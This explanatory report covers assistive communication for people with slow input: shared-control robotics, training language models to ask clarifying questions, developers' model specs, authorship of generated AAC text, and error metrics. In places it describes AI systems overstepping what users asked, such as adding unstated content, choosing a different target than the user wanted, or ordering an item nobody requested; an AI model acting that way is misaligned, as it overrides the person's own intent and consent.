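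The feeding experiment compared four levels of help: none, blending, the expected-cost method and full automation. Participants felt less in control with each increase in help, but their preferences did not follow the same order. They liked the expected-cost method better than blending, probably because it helped with the hard part at the beginning. On average they ranked steering without help above both blending and full automation, though not significantly. Full automation chose the bite itself, and one participant complained that it had ignored the marshmallow they wanted.

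A machine can weaken a person's sense of control even when it has the right goal. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) had 24 people steer a robot hand to a single object whose position the machine already had. They set the machine's share of control, α, to values between 0 and 1 without telling participants which. As the share rose, the hand took shorter paths, but people agreed less with statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." In some trials with a high machine share, though, the path was close to the shortest possible and the person's ratings were still above neutral.

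Collier and colleagues also looked for a way to estimate people's sense of control without asking them. They measured the angle between the direction a person commanded and the direction the arm actually moved. For example, if the person pushes right and the machine pushes forward at the same speed, an equal blend moves the arm at 45 degrees to the person's command. People tended to report less control when this angle was large. The measure requires no extra effort from the person, so it could suit someone who finds questionnaires exhausting. It would work less well with a noisy BCI, because if the arm exactly follows a misread command, the angle is zero even though the arm moved in a direction the person didn't intend.

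Collier and colleagues cite four studies, most outside robotics, in which automation strengthened people's sense of control rather than reducing it. According to the title of one, people credited themselves with an improvement even though they knew they had been assisted. This is good for the person's experience, but it means that feeling in control is weak evidence that they contributed. Measuring the contribution itself requires a comparison such as the random-input test.

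Nearly all of these findings come from people without disabilities, who may experience control differently. Collier and colleagues describe some exceptions, including a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries. Full automation took significantly less effort, but participants' average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. In another study, people with mobility impairments who used robot-assisted feeding also tended to prefer methods that took more effort but left them more control. A designer who considered only effort would choose the wrong method for many of these people.

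One option is to let people set the machine's share of control themselves. Northwestern University's *Shared Control* describes a study in which people with and without spinal cord injuries customised the sharing rule by saying what they wanted changed. In the last part of their experiment, Collier and colleagues gave participants a dial to set the share. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in 54% of trials, near full automation in 20%, and entirely manual in 5%. But the dial started at 0.5 in every trial, and in two-thirds of trials participants didn't touch it during the movement. The researchers suspect that using it took too much attention. Someone who steers with brain signals has even less attention to spare, so whoever chooses the starting value may in practice decide how much control that person has.

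## How often language-model assistants ask, and how they are trained to ask

A language model has a default, like the dial that started at 0.5, for how readily it asks a question instead of guessing. Its developer sets that default in training, thinking mostly of people who can answer in a few seconds.

### Why training favours an immediate answer

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually refine it with human preferences. People compare two replies to the same message and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward for training the assistant.

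Zhang, Knox and Choi suggested in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2025) that this practice teaches models to guess, because raters judge a reply only by the conversation before it. Suppose 70% of the people who send a certain message mean one thing and 30% mean another. Raters compare a reply that assumes the common meaning with one that asks which meaning the person intended. If each rater prefers the direct answer whenever it fits the meaning they have in mind, it wins 70% of comparisons, and the assistant learns to answer without asking.

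If the raters could see how each conversation ended, the question would look better to them, because it leads to the right answer for everyone, while the guess fails 30% of people. By the expected-cost rule, asking is better whenever answering takes less than 30% of the effort a wrong reply would waste.

### Scores for asking

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that help people stay in charge of their own decisions, including asking clarifying questions. For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, and the researchers selected 500 varied ones. In the clarification test, every message leaves out something crucial. Another OpenAI model, o3, graded each reply by starting at ten points and subtracting for faults. For example, a reply loses four points if it asks a question but not about the most important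 missing information.

The average score for asking was 24.2%, which is a grade, not the share of the time that models asked. Twelve of the older models scored under 10%, and according to Sturgeon and colleagues they virtually never asked. The newest models tested (Grok-4, Claude 4.1 Opus and two versions of GPT-5) scored between 62.2% and 81.4%. There appear to be no published scores for the leading models of late 2026, so these results show that asking became more common up to 2025 but not how common it is now.

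o3's grading seems reasonable. When 468 people judged a sample of replies across all six behaviours, o3's grades had an agreement score of 0.583 with their average, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Individual people's judgments scored only 0.320 against the average of the others.

An assistant with a high score may still suit an AAC user poorly. Every message in the test lacks something crucial, so an assistant that always asked a well-aimed question would score very well, even if it also asked when the answer was obvious. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may prefer the most useful reply they can get in one turn, even if the model has to make assumptions, and they discourage developers from trying to maximise the score.

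How well a model asks can also depend on what else the message contains. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9%, far above other models of its time, but almost any addition to the message lowered its score, including a limit on the length of the reply. An AAC user might well set such a limit to save reading, and that model would then have asked her fewer or worse questions.

### Rewards that look beyond the next reply

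Researchers have tried several ways to reward a question for what it leads to. An early one was *STaR-GATE*, which Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues published in 2024. One model questions a second model that plays a person with hidden preferences. A third model, which knows those preferences, writes a good answer to the person's request. The researchers keep the questions that make the questioning model more likely to produce that answer, then train the model on them. After two rounds, the trained model's answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. The reward applies to the whole conversation, so the researchers may keep a useless question if a useful one follows it.

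Zhang, Knox and Choi kept the usual comparison of two replies but preferred the one that led to better results later in the conversation. When a reply was a question such as "Which one do you mean?", they simulated answers from people with different interpretations, let the model respond to each, and checked whether each person got the answer they wanted. On ambiguous factual questions, this improved the accuracy score by 5% over the standard method. It also made the model 3% more accurate at judging when a clarifying question was necessary. The training signal records only which reply was better, so a question that helps slightly counts as much as one that helps greatly.

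*CollabLLM*, by Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), extends the simulation over several turns. For each possible reply, a model playing the user continues the conversation a few times, and the reward is the average quality of those continuations. Quality is task success plus how well the assistant engages the user, minus a penalty for length. In a test with 201 real people, participants were 17.6% more satisfied with the trained model than with the baseline and spent 10.4% less time. This is the best evidence that training with simulated users can save real people time, but the participants could type at ordinary speed.

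*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) introduced ReflectionDPO, which trains a student model using a teacher model instead of a final score. Only the teacher is given the user's preferences. When the student would act differently from the teacher, it learns to ask a question whose answer would have led it to the teacher's action. With users who were not in its training data, the student satisfied 6.1% more preferences than a model that only reasoned step by step. *ADAPT* also introduced a simulated kitchen, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues later used to test REVOIR. REVOIR outperformed the fine-tuned student while asking far fewer questions.

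### CIGAsk

The newest of these methods, CIGAsk (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026, *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*), gives separate rewards for choosing when to ask and for asking something useful. In its main test, which uses questions about financial tables, about 16% of the questions are ambiguous. In one example, the user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount", and the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model that had only been instructed to clarify asked for "more context". The simulated user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019 and answered correctly.

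The first reward in CIGAsk is for the final answer, scored by how many words it shares with the correct one. The second is the counterfactual information gain, which compares the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. Li and colleagues multiply this by 0.3, so the reward for the question is about 0.42. The probabilities come from a fixed reference model. When the researchers used the model being trained instead, the measure of usefulness shifted during training. That model asked about only 23% of ambiguous queries, and its answers were much worse.

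The third reward depends on whether human annotators labelled the query ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and loses 0.3 for not asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear query, and gets 0 for answering it directly.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The last column combines the asking rates with the 16% share of ambiguous queries.

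| Method | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Queries with a question, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed to answer at once | 0.312 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Instructed to ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% | 1,000 |
| Instructed to choose | 0.481 | 33% | 41% | 397 |
| Trained to imitate examples | 0.581 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Rewarded for the answer only | 0.683 | 9% | 4% | 43 |
| CIGAsk without the ambiguity reward | 0.736 | 17% | 4% | 58 |
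| CIGAsk without information gain | 0.744 | 76% | 17% | 262 |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% | 358 |

When the model was given only instructions and could choose whether to ask, it asked about clear queries more often than ambiguous ones. Training it to imitate roughly 1,300 example conversations didn't teach it to ask, although they included clarifying questions. Adding a reward for ambiguity made the model ask far more often, and adding one for information gain made its questions more useful. Without the ambiguity reward, its attempts at questions also failed about twice as often, either because it answered its own question or because it restated the query without asking anything.

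CIGAsk asks about a high proportion of ambiguous queries, but it also asks many needless questions. In every 1,000 queries, it asks something on 358, and about 218 of those (61%) are clear by the annotators' labels, because clear queries are much more common than ambiguous ones in this data. The model asked less often on two sets of general-knowledge questions, on about 5.6% and 9.4% of queries.

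### Simulated users who never tire

In CIGAsk, GPT-4o plays the user, with the true intent written into its prompt, and it answers every question quickly and cooperatively. The main version of the reward subtracts 0.3 when the model asks about a clear query, but otherwise has no penalty for taking up the user's time. For one of the other datasets, Li and colleagues subtracted 0.03 per turn in the early stage of training, but they did so to keep long conversations stable. They say that robustness to noisy or human replies remains to be studied.

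The other methods share this weakness to different degrees. All of them rely on language models to play the user or supply what the user would have said. *CollabLLM* at least penalises length, but it counts a word that takes half a second to type the same as one that takes half a minute. REVOIR's simulated user was somewhat more realistic because it was sometimes dismissive.

Such a policy would treat an open question and a list of options as equally good for a gaze typist if the answers were equally informative, so nothing in the reward would train the model to offer the list. "Which period are you asking about?" is a well-aimed question, and the simulated user replied "as of December 31, 2019". At four seconds per key, the pace of the man who tried SpeakFaster in the lab, that reply takes 92 seconds. Typing only "2019" takes 16 seconds, and choosing between the two years on a list would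 take perhaps 7.

A lower-scoring version of CIGAsk might suit her better. The full version asks about 300 more queries in every 1,000 than the version without the ambiguity reward, and its answer score is 0.059 higher. If that score were simply the share of right answers, the full version would get 59 more right, or about one for every five extra questions. At 16 seconds per reply, she would type for about 80 seconds for each extra right answer, so the version that asks less would be better for her unless a wrong answer wastes more time than that. Someone who replies in two seconds would spend about ten seconds per extra right answer, and the full version is probably better for them.

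Li and colleagues warn that a model trained on annotators' ambiguity labels may treat people differently depending on how they phrase things. AAC users often leave out words to save effort, and a message such as "window" would look ambiguous to an annotator who knows nothing about the room. A model trained on such labels would ask AAC users more questions than it asks other people, even though each answer takes them longer.

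Training conversations in which the user always replies also leave the model unprepared for silence. If the woman who types with her eyes has typed only "20" after eight seconds, the model hasn't been trained to wait for the rest, and it hasn't learned what to do if she decides the question isn't worth answering.

### Charging for the person's effort

A designer could correct much of this by subtracting effort from the training reward, as REVOIR does when it weighs a question:

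reward = quality of the result − λ × (seconds spent reading, answering and correcting)

Here λ converts seconds into quality. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the woman would spend up to 100 seconds typing to avoid a wrong answer. Then λ is 0.01. A six-letter reply takes her 24 seconds, equivalent to 0.24, while a choice from a list takes 7 seconds, or 0.07. If either reply would raise the chance of a right answer from 60% to 80%, a gain of 0.20, the list is worth showing but the typed question isn't. The typed question would be worth asking a fast typist, who enters six letters in three seconds, or 0.03.

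Adding this penalty alone to CIGAsk would not be enough. On an ambiguous query, asking instead of answering raises the ambiguity reward from −0.3 to +0.3. With λ at 0.01, that gain of 0.6 offsets the penalty for 60 seconds of the woman's typing, even if her reply doesn't improve the answer. The fixed reward for asking would also have to shrink or disappear, because whether a question is worth asking depends on who has to answer it.

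Training a separate model for each person would be impractical, but a single model can learn to respond to stated penalties. In *Learning steerable clarification policies with collaborative self-play* (2025), Berant, Chen and colleagues tell the model the penalty for each question and each generated word, then reward it for accuracy minus those penalties. The trained model changed its behaviour predictably with the stated penalties, including values it had not seen in training. An AAC assistant could set the penalties from records of how long the person takes to answer yes or no, choose from a list or type a letter, and update them as she tires.

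The reward should penalize the time users spend on corrections as well as on answers. If it penalizes only answering time, the model will learn to ask the slowest people least and guess for them most, although they also find it hardest to correct a wrong guess. Some simulated users should give one-word replies, have their answers misread, ignore questions, or let a mistake stand because fixing it is too tiring.

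No published study appears to have tested any of these training methods with AAC users. Even Berant and colleagues' adjustable model learned from simulated conversations. For a first test, researchers could give an existing model the measured answering times of a few gaze typists and switch users, then compare the effort these users spend and the mistakes they have to accept.

### What developers' rules say about guessing and asking

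Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025). An earlier version from February 2025, which Mowshowitz discusses in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, included a clause on stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions. Under this clause, the model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking for more input, which is the expected-cost rule in words. The clause was a "guideline", the weakest kind of rule, so context can override it without an explicit instruction. In principle, knowing that someone types with her eyes should therefore change how often the model asks.

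The October 2025 version tells the model to give a robust answer or a safe guess when the intent is unclear, "stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions as appropriate". Before an action that could have serious consequences, the model should lean towards asking if the person may have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not". This is sensible for a gaze typist, who may often hit the wrong key, provided that the model doesn't query every harmless slip.

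To avoid trivial questions, the same version has the model assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would. This assumption works less well for someone who depends on a ventilator and a carer. For longer tasks, OpenAI wants the model and the user to agree in advance on what the model may do, how much it may spend and when it must stop to ask. The agreement shouldn't require constant confirmations, because people might get used to approving everything automatically. An AAC user could benefit greatly from settling these matters once, perhaps with a carer's help, instead of answering the same question every day.

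OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgement for situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in practice. By his account, the model should cover several interpretations of an ambiguous question if it can, and otherwise seek clarification or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with people who might regret a request on reflection. For someone with slow input, an answer that covers several interpretations takes longer to read, and answering a question about possible regrets may take more effort than making the original request.

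The new version also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". This matters for an assistant that completes one-word messages, because it must infer far more than the person typed. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the model should disclose its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive. In one example, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. In KIberblick's summary, these conditions concern uncertainty and the stakes but not how hard it is for the person to answer, which the February 2025 clause covered at least in general terms.

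Nobody could previously override the rule about controlling side effects, but Mowshowitz notes that it is now a default that users can explicitly change. He regrets this, but it may help AAC users with slow input by letting them waive confirmations they find needless.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models takes a similar position in less rule-like language. It says Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and ask when there is genuine ambiguity. It lists unnecessary check-ins during simple tasks as a fault. On long tasks, where stopping for human input can waste a lot of time, it suggests making choices clear and reversible so that work can continue. It says the best moment to pause is just before a destructive action. This advice is close to what follows from the expected-cost rule, though it is mainly concerned with time lost on the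 task, not the effort of typing a reply.

Models often fall short of the rules their developers write for them. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new text. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested older models against their developers' rules, using each developer's own model as the judge. Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Some of the failures came from faults in the rules or the judging. For instance, judges marked replies as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, because the rule on imminent harm called for generic advice. OpenAI's later tests put the overall compliance of its later GPT-5 models in the mid-to-high 80s. None of these overall figures measures how well the models judge when to ask.

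A user can also write her own rule. "Always offer lists, not open questions" is 38 characters, or about two and a half minutes of gaze typing. If each list saved her 17 seconds, she would recover that time after about nine questions. The word "always" is worth typing because KIberblick reports that the new Model Spec tells models not to treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the person says so.

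## Authorship when the machine supplies the words

An assistant can correctly infer what a person wants and still express it in words the person would never choose. Suppose the woman who typed "window" wants it opened because the room is hot, and her assistant says, "Could you please open the window? Thank you so much!" The carer opens it, but with time to type, the woman would have written "Open the window, I'm boiling".

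One polite sentence from the device does little harm, but over months the people around her come to think she is more formal and less funny than she is. If her carer starts to suspect that the device makes up her sentences, he may also doubt her when she says her medication is too strong.

In *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*, Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025) point out that most speaking devices suit predictable exchanges, such as ordering a coffee. AAC users also want to tell stories, show their personality and sound like people from their own culture.

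### What AAC users think of generated text

Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023), in *The less I type, the better*, had 12 AAC users try live suggestions from a language model in three situations: extending a short reply, answering a question about their own life and asking for help. Participants thought such phrases could save time and physical and mental effort, but wanted them to reflect their own style. Most found the suggestions very useful, though occasionally none of the four offered was suitable.

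*Aging Up AAC* (2024), which examines communication apps for autistic adults, describes AAC users as enthusiastic about language models but cautious, partly because it is hard to make a model produce exactly what someone wants to say. *Why So Serious?* (Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which AAC users feared that relying on generated replies would make people think they were unable to communicate or unwilling to make the effort.

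Weinberg and his co-authors wanted to know whether AAC users would accept less control when a reply has to be fast, so they studied jokes. They first interviewed seven AAC users. Six said the moment for a joke passes quickly, but four of the seven cared more about expressing it well than about getting it out in time. Five of the seven then tried four interfaces in role-played conversations with a researcher. Three let them steer the model by selecting keywords or parts of the conversation. The fourth, Full-auto, offered one joke at a time based on the transcript.

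Four people tried Full-auto. Two liked it best because it was simple. The third asked for a new suggestion at least 24 times, edited and used three of the suggestions, and otherwise typed their own jokes. The fourth typed everything himself, probably because his gaze keyboard covered the suggestions.

The researcher asked one of the two who liked it about pineapple on pizza, and she sent the model's answer, which compared the taste to a funky dance party. The model had no information on whether she liked pineapple. When asked how well the AI had matched her intentions, she replied, "It matched my intentions and also influenced it."

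Weinberg and colleagues conclude that AAC users are willing to trade control for speed when timing is critical. That is a broad conclusion to draw from two people making jokes in a role play, where misstating their opinion of pizza does no harm. Participants also thought the interface that let them select the remark they were reacting to matched their intentions best.

Gavin Clifton, a writer who uses AAC, disputes the idea that slow, letter-by-letter speech is the authentic kind. He argues in Communication Matters' *When the Conversation Doesn’t Wait* (2026) that timing is part of his personality, and that the man still building a sentence while the banter moved on "wasn't the authentic me". He now uses a tool that turns a few keywords into relaxed conversation. But he also co-writes songs using eye-gaze and switch devices, without any generated text, and takes as long as each song needs.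 He wants to choose his own pace rather than have his disability determine it.

### A model trained on one man's messages

The model in the joke study had not learned how its users normally talk. Tobias Weinberg, who led that study and lost his speech at 15, later built one that had learned from him. For an autoethnography he and colleagues published in 2026, he logged the 19,764 messages he typed in face-to-face conversations over seven months. He removed some, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on the rest, and used it on his phone for three months. Suggestions appeared after his cursor as he typed, and he could accept as many words of each as he liked.

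He accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages, about 2%, and most often took one word. When he accepted something, though, he took every word offered about three-quarters of the time. In his diary, he rated his control over how the app represented his voice at 3.9 out of 5 on average.

The model reproduced his mixture of English and Argentine Spanish. When he was explaining to a colleague what a knish is, it supplied a definition containing "basically" and "stuff", as he would have put it. But it also added references to his religious background at work and completed a story about his family with details he had mentioned only once or twice. During an academic conversation, he accepted a clause he had not planned to write, because it was accurate.

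Logging changed what he said even before the model existed. He swore less and avoided dark jokes because he didn't want the model to learn them, and once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. He then removed swearing and similar material from the training data because he wanted to decide for himself when to use it. The resulting model sounded like a better-behaved version of him. That suited him, but his own speech could gradually become more polite if he accepted many of its suggestions.

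His friends often read his screen as he typed, so they sometimes mistook suggestions he hadn't accepted for his own words. One told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

Weinberg types about 31 words a minute without suggestions and can easily ignore poor ones, so his 2% is weak evidence of how much of a gaze typist's speech a similar model would write.

The sound of a device's voice can also misrepresent a person. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Weinberg, Hong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 AAC users in eight countries. Most considered their current voice adequate for communicating, but a majority rated it poorly for ease of personalisation. Non-binary, transgender and non-US-born respondents were less likely to feel the voice matched who they were. The researchers then interviewed six AAC users who had heard AI voices designed to reflect their cultural background. For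 these participants, a fitting voice involved recognising themselves and feeling that they belonged, as well as the right accent.

Weinberg had used voices that sounded nothing like him for more than ten years before he heard an AI voice with an Argentine accent, and he was happier than he had expected. After the company behind it updated its model, the accent sometimes changed mid-sentence.

Not everyone wants a more natural voice. According to Zisk and Niemeijer (2025), in *Let's Look Before We Leap*, some AAC users have come to regard a particular computer-generated voice as their own. Both authors work for AssistiveWare, which makes AAC apps, and Zisk uses AAC.

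### Bradford Smith's replies

Bradford Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak, was the third person to receive an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-computer interface company. In 2025 he announced on X that he was typing with his brain, and invited questions. He drafted replies with Grok, a chatbot from another of Musk's companies, using notes he had written. Tangermann, in the online magazine Futurism, quotes his explanation: "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft."

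In his statement, Smith distinguishes being responsible for a message from composing it. His notes supplied the substance of the replies, so he has a stronger claim to them than the woman had to the pizza joke. He was also writing posts, so he could check each draft without a listener waiting.

Still, someone who reads "I am typing this with my brain" could easily assume that Smith typed the replies letter by letter. The difference matters to anyone judging how well the implant works, since a fluent paragraph might reflect Grok's ability more than the implant's. It also matters to anyone who reads the replies as a testimonial, because they can't tell whether any enthusiasm about Neuralink was in Smith's notes or came from a chatbot with the same owner.

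### Facilitated communication

AAC has seen a much more serious dispute about authorship, over facilitated communication. In this method, a helper called a facilitator holds a disabled person's hand or arm over a keyboard or letter board, supposedly to steady it while the person points. Rosemary Crossley, an Australian educator, developed the method in the 1970s with children who had severe cerebral palsy. Douglas Biklen, a professor of special education, brought it to the United States around 1990, where it spread quickly, especially among people working with autistic children.

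People who had never spoken appeared to write fluent sentences. Some messages accused relatives of sexual abuse, which led authorities to separate families. Courts and researchers therefore needed to know who was writing the messages.

A message-passing test checks authorship by giving the person information that the helper lacks. In the simplest version, the helper leaves the room while a tester shows the person an object, such as a key. The helper then returns and supports the person's hand while they type the object's name.

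In another version, the two sit side by side with a screen between them, and each sees a picture the other can't. Sometimes the pictures match and sometimes they differ, and the helper doesn't know which. The person then types what they saw, with the helper's support.

| Person sees | Helper sees | Typed if the person is the author | Typed if the helper is the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Key | "key" | "key" |
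| Key | Nothing | "key" | A guess |
| Key | Cup | "key" | "cup" |

The first row resembles everyday use, in which the helper usually knows the answer too, so success there is not evidence of who chose the words. The third row is the most informative because the two explanations predict different words.

In 1993 Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues tested facilitated communication by showing pictures of familiar objects to 12 people with autism and nine facilitators. No one typed a correct answer unless the facilitator had seen the same picture. When the pictures differed, the typed word often named the facilitator's picture. Later research has confirmed this pattern. Griffiths and colleagues report that in blinded tests the messages "overwhelmingly" came from the facilitator, and cite a review of work from 2014 to 2018 that found no new evidence of authorship by the disabled person. The American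 Psychological Association and the International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication are among the bodies that advise against or prohibit the method.

Most facilitators were sincere. People can make small movements without noticing, as players do when they push the pointer on a Ouija board. A facilitator who expects a certain letter can guide a person's hand towards it while feeling that the other person is moving it. Janyce Boynton, a facilitator who had believed in the method, gave it up after tests showed that she had written the messages herself. She later wrote about the harm the method can do.

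Defenders of facilitated communication reply that a formal test makes people anxious and undermines their trust in the helper, and that naming objects on demand is unusually hard for some autistic people. They also point to individuals who eventually learned to type without being touched. Anxiety or trouble finding words could explain a blank or a wrong answer, but not why the person would type "cup" when only the helper had seen one. Someone who types without touch or prompting is clearly the author of those messages, but this doesn't show who wrote their earlier ones. Removing touch isn't enough to establish authorship, because in some newer variants the helper holds the letter board and can still influence the choice by moving it or giving cues.

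### Where the comparison with language models holds

Griffiths and colleagues argue that some uses of language models in AAC are similar enough to facilitated communication to carry the same ethical risk. In one demonstration, they gave ChatGPT one side of a chat about rain and a Friday pub crawl and had it supply the other. The replies sounded friendly and fitted the conversation, but contained nothing about the supposed speaker. In another, they gave it a short profile of a woman from Mansfield who likes Marvel comics and Manchester City, and it produced a new line of small talk whenever they typed "next". A relative or therapist might write such a profile, and it might contain their assumptions about the person instead of what the person thinks.

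In both demonstrations, as in the first row of the table, the output would look right whether or not the disabled person had contributed anything. A family may be delighted by how talkative someone has become, and the people who built the device may honestly believe that it conveys that person's thoughts, but their sincerity doesn't show that the words are the person's own. A speech implant has a similar problem when its language model outweighs a weak brain signal.

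The comparison with facilitated communication fails for someone who can select letters without help. The woman who types with her eyes moves them herself, so nobody needs to ask whether she can communicate. She can reject a sentence, turn off the suggestions, or spell out later that the device's words weren't what she meant. Software can also record which words she typed and which a model added, whereas facilitated communication leaves no such record. Griffiths and colleagues accept that not every device with a language model would become "techno-FC".

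Some people fall between these cases because they can select a button reliably but can't read well enough to check a sentence. For them, pressing "speak" may show only that they wanted the device to say something. A version of the message-passing test could help. A tester would show the person something the device has no information about, then see whether the person can communicate it using the device.

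### Does approving a sentence make it one's own?

People often put their names to words that someone else wrote. A minister delivers a speechwriter's text, and mourners sign printed cards. On one view, a sentence belongs to an AAC user if she understood it, could have refused it and chose to send it. AAC users already rely on stored phrases, many of which other people selected for them. Zisk and Niemeijer argue that independent, expert users have the right to decide what to trade for speed. It would also be unfair to demand that a disabled person compose every word when a manager can send a generated email without anyone asking who wrote it.

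The opposing view is that approval means much less when refusing takes a lot of effort. A minister who dislikes a paragraph can send it back with a few words. If the woman takes 4 seconds per key, typing "Open the window, I'm boiling" takes her 112 seconds, while choosing a polite version from a list takes 13. Her choice shows only that her own wording wasn't worth another 99 seconds to her at that moment. When she is tired, she may even accept a sentence she knows is wrong. A fast typist could write the same sentence in about 7 seconds, so if he accepts the polite version, it is probably close to what he wants.

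The list also limits what she can approve. Choosing one of three suggestions provides at most 1.6 bits of information, whereas a 28-character sentence contains about 59 bits at the rate measured for the Dasher test sentences. So nearly all the wording comes from the machine, but she may still be the author. Saying "I do" at a wedding provides at most one bit, yet the promise is the speaker's because the question was clear and the speaker could have said no.

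The two sides are partly answering different questions. One is whether she stands by what the sentence says, which her approval can establish if she can read it and reject it without much trouble. The other is whether the sentence shows how she thinks and talks, and her approval is poor evidence of that. For most requests only the first question matters. The second matters for a love letter or a eulogy. It also matters when a psychiatrist judges a patient's mood partly from her phrasing, because the psychiatrist is partly assessing the model if it chose the words.

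A person's approval of generated text is least reliable when they are still learning language. Griffiths and colleagues note that a child may not yet have a finished thought to express. In their example, a therapist and child look at a photograph, and the therapist asks how the child felt that day and who was there. The child selects "nervous", "me" and "Mom". A model could turn those words into a fluent paragraph, but the child would miss the chance to work out what to say next, and might be unable to tell whether the paragraph was true. Zisk and Niemeijer likewise expect generated messages to help mainly people who are fully literate and find typing physically hard, since they would put their effort into checking messages instead of typing them.

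### Drafts, verbatim mode and disclosure

A device can make approval more meaningful by showing the whole draft before speaking it and marking the words the user did not type. Listeners may also read the screen, so only the user should see drafts unless she chooses otherwise. She should also be able to accept part of a sentence, so that keeping "open the window" and dropping "thank you so much" takes one selection instead of a long edit.

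A model trained on a person's own writing can reduce how much she has to edit, but she needs control over what it learns. She should be able to pause the logging and delete old messages. Weinberg and colleagues suggest several small models for different sides of a person's life, so that a joke meant for friends doesn't turn up in a meeting. The device would then have to recognise the situation, or she would have to make another selection. She should also be able to keep an old version of the model or voice when the company releases a new one.

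In a verbatim mode, the device speaks exactly what the person typed, including fragments, swearing and unusual spellings. The mode should be available with a single selection and work without an internet connection. It lets the person be blunt, and helps them show that a statement is theirs when someone doubts it. It is slow, so it suits short or important messages better than a long conversation. For someone with a speech implant, verbatim can only mean adding nothing to the decoded words, because the decoder itself relies on a language model.

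A user can't decide whether to tell others about generated text unless she knows that the device is producing it. Zisk and Niemeijer warn that companies sometimes add AI features without saying so clearly or offering a way to opt out. They also distinguish text that misrepresents a person from text that others merely presume does. Some people already doubt that AAC users are the source of their own messages, and a compulsory "written with AI" label on every sentence would give those people another reason to ignore the messages.

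The user should therefore normally decide whether to disclose that she uses suggestions. She might tell her friends once, label her public posts, much as Smith explained his, and say nothing when she orders a coffee. A private record of which words she typed herself would let her respond if someone questioned her authorship, although Weinberg's experience suggests that keeping one could make her more guarded.

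Other people sometimes also have a strong claim to know who chose the words. A doctor who needs consent to an operation should be sure that the patient gave it. The doctor can ask for the answer in verbatim mode, where typing "yes" takes 12 seconds at four seconds a key.

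## Measuring overreach and needless questions

A developer has to judge thousands of outputs to tell whether a new version of an assistant is better than the old one, and the usual scores leave out many of the errors that matter to someone with slow input.

### Four kinds of error

Suppose the woman types "window" because her room is stifling and she wants the window opened. Her assistant can go wrong in at least four ways.

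| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong meaning | It asks the carer to close the window |
| Added content | It says "Open the window, I feel ill", though she feels fine |
| Unauthorised action | It opens the window and also orders a fan |
| Needless question | It asks whether she wants the window opened or closed |

All of these except the needless question are forms of overreach. They need separate counts because they have different causes. Better guessing reduces wrong meanings, but an assistant that understands her perfectly can still order a fan she never asked for. Testers should also count the requests she gave up on, since an assistant that did nothing would otherwise have a perfect record.

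### Scores for text and for finished tasks

Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the reference text. Card and colleagues used it for T15's prompted sentences. Task success records only whether the person got the result they wanted. The table shows both measures for the woman's request, with "Open the window" as the reference.

| What the assistant does | Word error rate | Task success |
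|---|---|---|
| Says "Close the window" | 33% | No |
| Says "Could you open the window?" | 67% | Yes |
| Says "Open the window, I feel ill" | 100% | Yes |
| Says "Open the window" and orders a fan | 0% | Yes |
| Asks a needless question, then says "Open the window" | 0% | Yes |

Word error rate penalizes wrongly asking for the window to be closed less than politely asking for it to be opened. It also does not count the fan or the question as errors. Task success detects the wrong meaning but none of the other errors.

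Real transcripts show the same problem. *SMART* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares how two commercial speech recognisers transcribed a 12-word sentence from a TED talk. One dropped "not", reversing the meaning, and had an error rate of 8.3%. The other kept "not" but added "Uh, well" and had an error rate of 16.7%. Across all the test recordings, the recogniser that dropped "not" had the lower error rate (9.6% against 11.1%), but meaning-changing errors affected slightly more of its words (3.6% against 3.4%).

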